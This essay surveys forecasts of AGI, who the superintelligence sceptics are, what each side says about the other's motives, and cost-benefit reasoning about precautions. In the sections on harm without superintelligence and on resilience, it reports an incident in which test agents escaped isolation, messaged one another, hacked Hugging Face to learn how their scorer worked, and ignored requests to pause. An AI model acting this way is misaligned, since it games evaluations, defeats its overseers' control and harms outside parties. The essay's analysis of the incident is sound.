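The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly asks a standing panel of experts and superforecasters the same kinds of question and checks their answers against events. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes this work as a three-year project that also tracks the public's expectations. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

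The panel's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% (half of 80%), although newspapers tend to shorten the result to "experts expect AGI in 2050".

The panel may be too cautious. The institute itself wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters had also underestimated progress in a 2022 tournament, where experts gave an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025.

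People who predict earlier dates have recently done better on such questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median date for machines better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. This is some evidence for short timelines, but next year's test scores are much easier to predict than when a machine will be able to do everything.

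### Who the sceptics are

The writers around the Discovery Institute, such as Gilder and Robert Marks, have objected on metaphysical grounds since long before language models. In 2002 the institute published *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, in which several critics argued with Ray Kurzweil. Its 1998 fundraising plan, leaked the following year, lists the defeat of scientific materialism as a goal, so the institute would not welcome a machine that could think.

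Academics who study the mind, such as Iris van Rooij, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell, object that AI companies have a crude idea of intelligence, but mostly do not dispute materialism. Van Rooij and her colleagues also want AI to be used again as a tool for understanding people, a use they think the industry's ambitions have crowded out.

Among other sceptics, LeCun and Chollet each have a company working on a different approach to AI, and Brooks and Gary Marcus founded a robotics firm together. They are optimistic about machines in general, and some expect human-level AI within their own careers.

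The industry's political critics focus mainly on what AI companies do now. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term that helps companies cut wages and take other people's work. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who says Google forced her out in 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker attacks the technology billionaires' plans for space and superintelligence in *More Everything Forever* (2025).

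Gilder admires entrepreneurs and distrusts regulators, while Bender and Hanna hold roughly the opposite views. The sceptics' agreement that superintelligence isn't coming is less impressive than it looks, because each reaches it from premises that most of the others reject.

### What each side says about the other's motives

The most common charge against proponents is that they are selling something. *The Economist*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, said that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Saying that a product might end the world makes the company behind it sound worth investing in. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), some sceptics add that talk of doom distracts people from present harms and could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones. LeCun similarly told TVW's readers that the "biggest danger" is that a few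 companies will control AI, and with it what everyone reads.

Some sceptics also charge that belief in superintelligence is a religion for people who don't have one, promising a coming power, a last judgement and, for some, eternal life. Gilder calls the vision an eschaton, the theological term for the end of history. Becker and Torres, who agree with him on little else, say similar things.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined sceptics' motives in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He thought that most scepticism up to then was honest debate, but that companies might come to promote it to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had promoted doubt that smoking causes cancer. He thought this would probably work, because the subject is uncertain and there are plenty of sincere sceptics to quote.

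Baum's forecast has come only partly true. In 2026 Amodei, who runs a leading AI company, called for a slower pace and proposed legislation. The investor Marc Andreessen fits Baum's account better. In a 2023 essay he dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people, and divided those who warn of it into sincere "Baptists" and "bootleggers" who would profit from regulation. Andreessen's own firm invests heavily in AI and would profit from a lack of regulation.

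David Wood (2025), a futurist who has written his own book about the singularity, reviews Becker's book in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*. He says it satisfies readers' hunger "to be scornful of some of the world's wealthiest people". He agrees with Becker that these people overrate themselves outside their own fields and are naive about colonising other planets, but complains that Becker concludes from their faults that superintelligence is imaginary. He says Becker treats Musk's mistakes about Mars as a reason to ignore Musk on AI, and Bostrom's offensive remarks about race as a reason to ignore Bostrom.

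Wood's better objections are to Becker's arguments. According to Wood, Becker assumes that superintelligence would require a complete understanding and copy of the brain. Developers have built capable systems without either. Wood also says Becker treats the end of Moore's law as the end of progress, and he lists several other ways to improve AI systems. But he also compares Becker to people who deny climate change. Like Becker's remarks on Mars, that comparison does little to help a reader judge whether superintelligence is feasible.

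### When a motive matters

C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father say that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. His mother replied, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Even if the father had terrible reasons for saying it, anyone can check the claim by measuring a triangle.

The same is true of most arguments about superintelligence. Chalmers's premises would be no weaker if he owned shares in OpenAI. Gebru and Torres object that nobody can properly test an AGI, a system meant to do everything, because there is no list of what it should do. That objection doesn't depend on their history of the ideas behind AGI.

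Motives matter when readers have to take a claim on trust. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads, so readers should ask what the company would gain by exaggerating. The same caution applies when LeCun says that language models are a dead end, since he has raised a billion dollars for an alternative. In his case, readers can at least look at what the models do.

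Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, before his Anthropic equity had vested, according to NDTV. He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. His willingness to give up unvested equity is good evidence that he means it, but not that he is right, since people have given up much more for mistaken beliefs.

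Sometimes nobody can tell whether a forecast reflects knowledge or motive. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but their salaries and shares also depend on rapid progress, and they work with colleagues who expect it.

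### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks won him a Turing Award and a Nobel prize. He left Google in 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Until then he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He said he changed his mind because many copies of one model can each learn from different data and then share everything at once, whereas people can pass on only what they can put into words. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

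Hofstadter changed his mind more abruptly. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it had answered October 2016. A year later he told an interviewer that AI terrified him and that people might soon be as far below it as cockroaches are below us. He had spent his career arguing that thought depends on loops in which a mind represents itself, and he had not expected so much from networks that pass information in only one direction to produce each word. His surprise is evidence against his own theory, but weaker evidence about how far such networks can go.

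Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, said that he and his colleagues had expected AI to take "decades or centuries" and now thought it might take only a few years. LeCun still disagrees, though the three know the technology about equally well, so expertise doesn't settle the matter.

Some proponents now expect AGI later than they once did. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", said in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in his scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

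The changes of 2026 were mostly about danger. For most of the previous two years, those who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A sceptic could accept everything that alarmed people that summer and still doubt that superintelligence is coming, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent.

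## If the sceptics are right, does the danger go away?

Landgrebe and Smith, who think the brain is too complex for any computer to model, gave their book the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. A summary of the book, quoted in Mind Matters' *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023), says the fear of radical changes to human society is "founded on an error", because systems more powerful than humans are impossible. Gilder dismisses the worries of the Asilomar participants for much the same reason.

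If superintelligence is impossible, it will never kill anyone. But the advice not to be afraid also assumes that nothing less than superintelligence could do serious harm. Cars and the printing press changed society radically without being more intelligent than the people who owned them. According to the summary, an AI system also could not be "evil" or "will" a takeover. Bostrom's argument that an AI's goals could make it dangerous doesn't depend on either, since even a machine that counts sand can be dangerous without malice.

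### Serious harm without superintelligence

During OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They obtained credentials and some private data. METR thinks the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the attack did not improve their scores.

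None of this required a superintelligence. OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The swarm's agents sometimes blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued anyway. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the human brain, the agents still got into Hugging Face's servers. The damage was limited, but similar agents on a hospital's network could have done much more harm.

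Commentators disagree about how to describe the incident. An article from the University of Sydney says that the models were simply optimising, and that people interpret the story as an awakening because chatbots talk like us. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, takes some comfort that the system set itself no high-level goals and was "just trying to cheat on a test". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that people who play the incident down because the AI was only doing what it was told are missing the point. The three differ little on the facts. Proponents said that a machine might do harm by pursuing a goal through means that nobody wanted, and never said that it had to wake up first.

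The incident is weak evidence about whether superintelligence is feasible, because hacking is a single domain in which a program can quickly find out whether an attempt has worked. It also doesn't show how models behave in ordinary use. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack, but METR did not check that claim.

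Marcus doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, but he still calls the attack a wake-up call. He expects more like it because people have been able to get past every guardrail so far. He wants companies to slow down or pause until they have improved security, but he thinks they will do so only if the law makes them pay for the harm they cause.

Other critics of the industry argue that talk of extinction distracts from damage people can already observe, as the online essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The complaint may still be fair about legislators, who have limited time to divide between issues.

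Some disasters, such as human extinction, may well require a machine far more capable than today's, but even these may not require superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A system that far surpassed people at hacking, biology and persuasion but could not run a restaurant would not meet his definition, and it could still be extremely dangerous. Kelly's doubts that a machine could be better than people at everything are therefore little reassurance.

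### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Andrew Ng's remark about Mars is the best-known statement of the view that preparation can wait. It comes from a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, in which he said he saw no "realistic path" from the AI work of the time to the disasters people feared. He used the comparison again in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He did expect AI to put people out of work, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. But in his later *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum, he still called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

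Stuart Russell answered this view in *Human Compatible*. He argued that when to start work depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting for forty-nine. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. A closer comparison would be humanity planning to move to Mars without considering what it will breathe. Russell likened experts who promise that the technology will never succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the petrol will run out first.

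*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing advanced AI, applies the point about timing to governments. It says they will need years to build the necessary expertise and institutions. Suppose this takes 15 years and superintelligence is 40 years away. A government that knew the date could safely wait 25 years before starting. But if 40 years is only its best guess, and it sees a 10% chance of superintelligence within 15 years, any delay adds to the risk of being unprepared.

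A more defensible version of Ng's position is that people cannot do useful work on a machine whose design they do not know. Much of what anyone might have written in 1990 about controlling AI would have concerned programs made of explicit rules, and little of it would help with a language model. This is a good reason to put off some technical research, but not to put off training inspectors or protecting whistleblowers. According to a comment in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun once took an intermediate position, that people should talk about the problem but not yet act on it.

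### Putting numbers on precaution

Proponents can reply to most sceptics without first settling who is right about feasibility. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, A is the loss that a precaution would avert and C is its cost, the precaution pays when

p × A > C

In an example with invented figures, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and a government is considering two precautions. Slowing AI development would cost $1 trillion and halve the chance of catastrophe, so A is $50 trillion. A programme of audits and early warnings would cost $5 billion and reduce the chance by a tenth, so A is $10 trillion. The table shows what these figures imply.

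| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss averted by slowing down | Worth $1 trillion? | Expected loss averted by audits | Worth $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 trillion | Yes | $1 trillion | Yes |
| 1% | $500 billion | No | $100 billion | Yes |
| One in a million | $50 million | No | $10 million | No |

Slowing down pays only if the chance is above 2%, but the audits pay at anything above 0.05%.

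Real estimates fall on both sides of the higher figure. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and sceptics put it at 0.1%. On the figures above, only the concerned group should support the slowdown, but both groups should pay for the audits, which would avert an expected loss of $10 billion even by the sceptics' estimate.

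Doubts about feasibility lower p, the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance that it is catastrophic if it does. Someone who is 95% sure that it will never arrive, and who thinks it would have a one in five chance of being catastrophic if it did, should put p at 1%. For p to be one in a million, she would have to be 99.9995% sure. Gilder may be that confident, but a reader who only finds his argument persuasive should not be, because many careful people have found mistakes in arguments of its kind.

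### Invented probabilities and real costs

An existential catastrophe would surely cost more than $100 trillion. If it cost more than twenty times that, even the sceptics' 0.1% would justify the slowdown. If the loss included trillions of people who might otherwise live in the future, almost any probability would justify almost any policy. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, which *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little you trust him, he can always name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubts.

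Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that people can reason tolerably well about a chance of one in 100, or with practice one in 10,000, but only confuse themselves at one in a billion. That distinction seems sensible. Proponents who think the chance is 10% are well within the range people can reason about, but anyone who falls back on "even one in a billion" is making the mugger's argument.

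Narayanan and Kapoor reject the larger figures too. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe such estimates as speculation made to look rigorous through "pseudo-quantification". Their *AI as Normal Technology* explains why. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the pack. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or an exact model of future ones, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

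Lohn makes a related point, that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose you have seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one side has a star and at most four do, and a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one in three. Similarly, two experts may both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% when one has strong evidence that it probably won't happen and the other has almost no evidence either way. Lohn would therefore ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. When there is as little evidence as the second expert has, funding more research may be wiser than any restriction.

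Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers could take those measurements years before any impact, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence about AI may come too late. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to spend on it, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were tiny. To decide on the audits in the example, it needs to know only whether the chance is above 0.05%, not the exact figure.

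The formula can also mislead by counting only the money spent on a precaution. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful AI, those companies, or the governments that supervised them, would gain a lot of power. Suppose that slowing down in this way cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% but raised the chance of an equally costly tyranny by one percentage point. Even without counting the money spent on it, the precaution would then do $500 billion more harm than good.

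### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding harm from any source, which they call resilience, than restrict who can build AI. To protect people from fraudulent emails written with AI, for example, they would improve spam filters and train staff, because a request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. To prevent attacks with engineered viruses, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

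They argue that restrictions on development would be hard to enforce. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they warn that a government that tried to enforce restrictions anyway would need ever greater powers, perhaps including control over what researchers may publish. They note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later gave up most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

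The attack on Hugging Face supports them on one point. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company could not use leading American models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones, so restrictions on powerful AI hindered a victim.

The attack fits less well with their argument that a system which took its instructions too literally would fail in some minor setting, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with anything important. The minor setting in this case was connected to other people's computers, and OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed training only after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving one another messages, but the leaders who handled a related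 security problem in July did not know how significant this was.

A more basic limit of resilience is that people can recover from a disaster only if they are still in charge afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

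### Policies that do and do not depend on who is right

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with three authors of "AI 2027", Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They disagree about whether superintelligence is likely within a decade, but they agree on a fairly long list of policies:

- AI developers should disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors.
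- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should hire people who understand AI and can follow its progress.
- Nobody should give present AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Governments should watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI, which would be dangerous even if it stopped well short of an explosion.

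All of these would be useful even if superintelligence were impossible. An auditor can check whether a company can contain its test agents without judging the sceptics' arguments from Gödel. The same is true of independent incident investigations, which METR has called for, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But agreement has led to little action. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not yet seen concrete federal measures on transparency, auditing or protection for safety research.

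Other policies look sensible or harmful depending on whether superintelligence is feasible and near:

| Policy | If superintelligence is near and hard to control | If it is distant or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Let anyone download powerful models | Nobody can recall a dangerous one | More people can study AI and defend themselves with it |
| License only a few developers | Governments can watch them closely | A few companies gain power, and many products share the same flaws |
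| Limit how fast AI may improve | People gain time to make it safe | People wait longer for useful technology |

Gilder could accept a ban on superintelligence, since it would forbid only what he thinks nobody can do. But he would have reason to object to its enforcement, because inspectors could not wait for a superintelligence to appear and would have to restrict real research that might lead to one.

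The two groups also accept that either could be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if companies deployed a system at least as capable and adaptable as the best humans within the next decade, AI would no longer be a normal technology. The "AI 2027" group agrees that until such a system exists, AI will mostly behave like a normal technology. The two groups are now working together on measurements that would show which future is coming.
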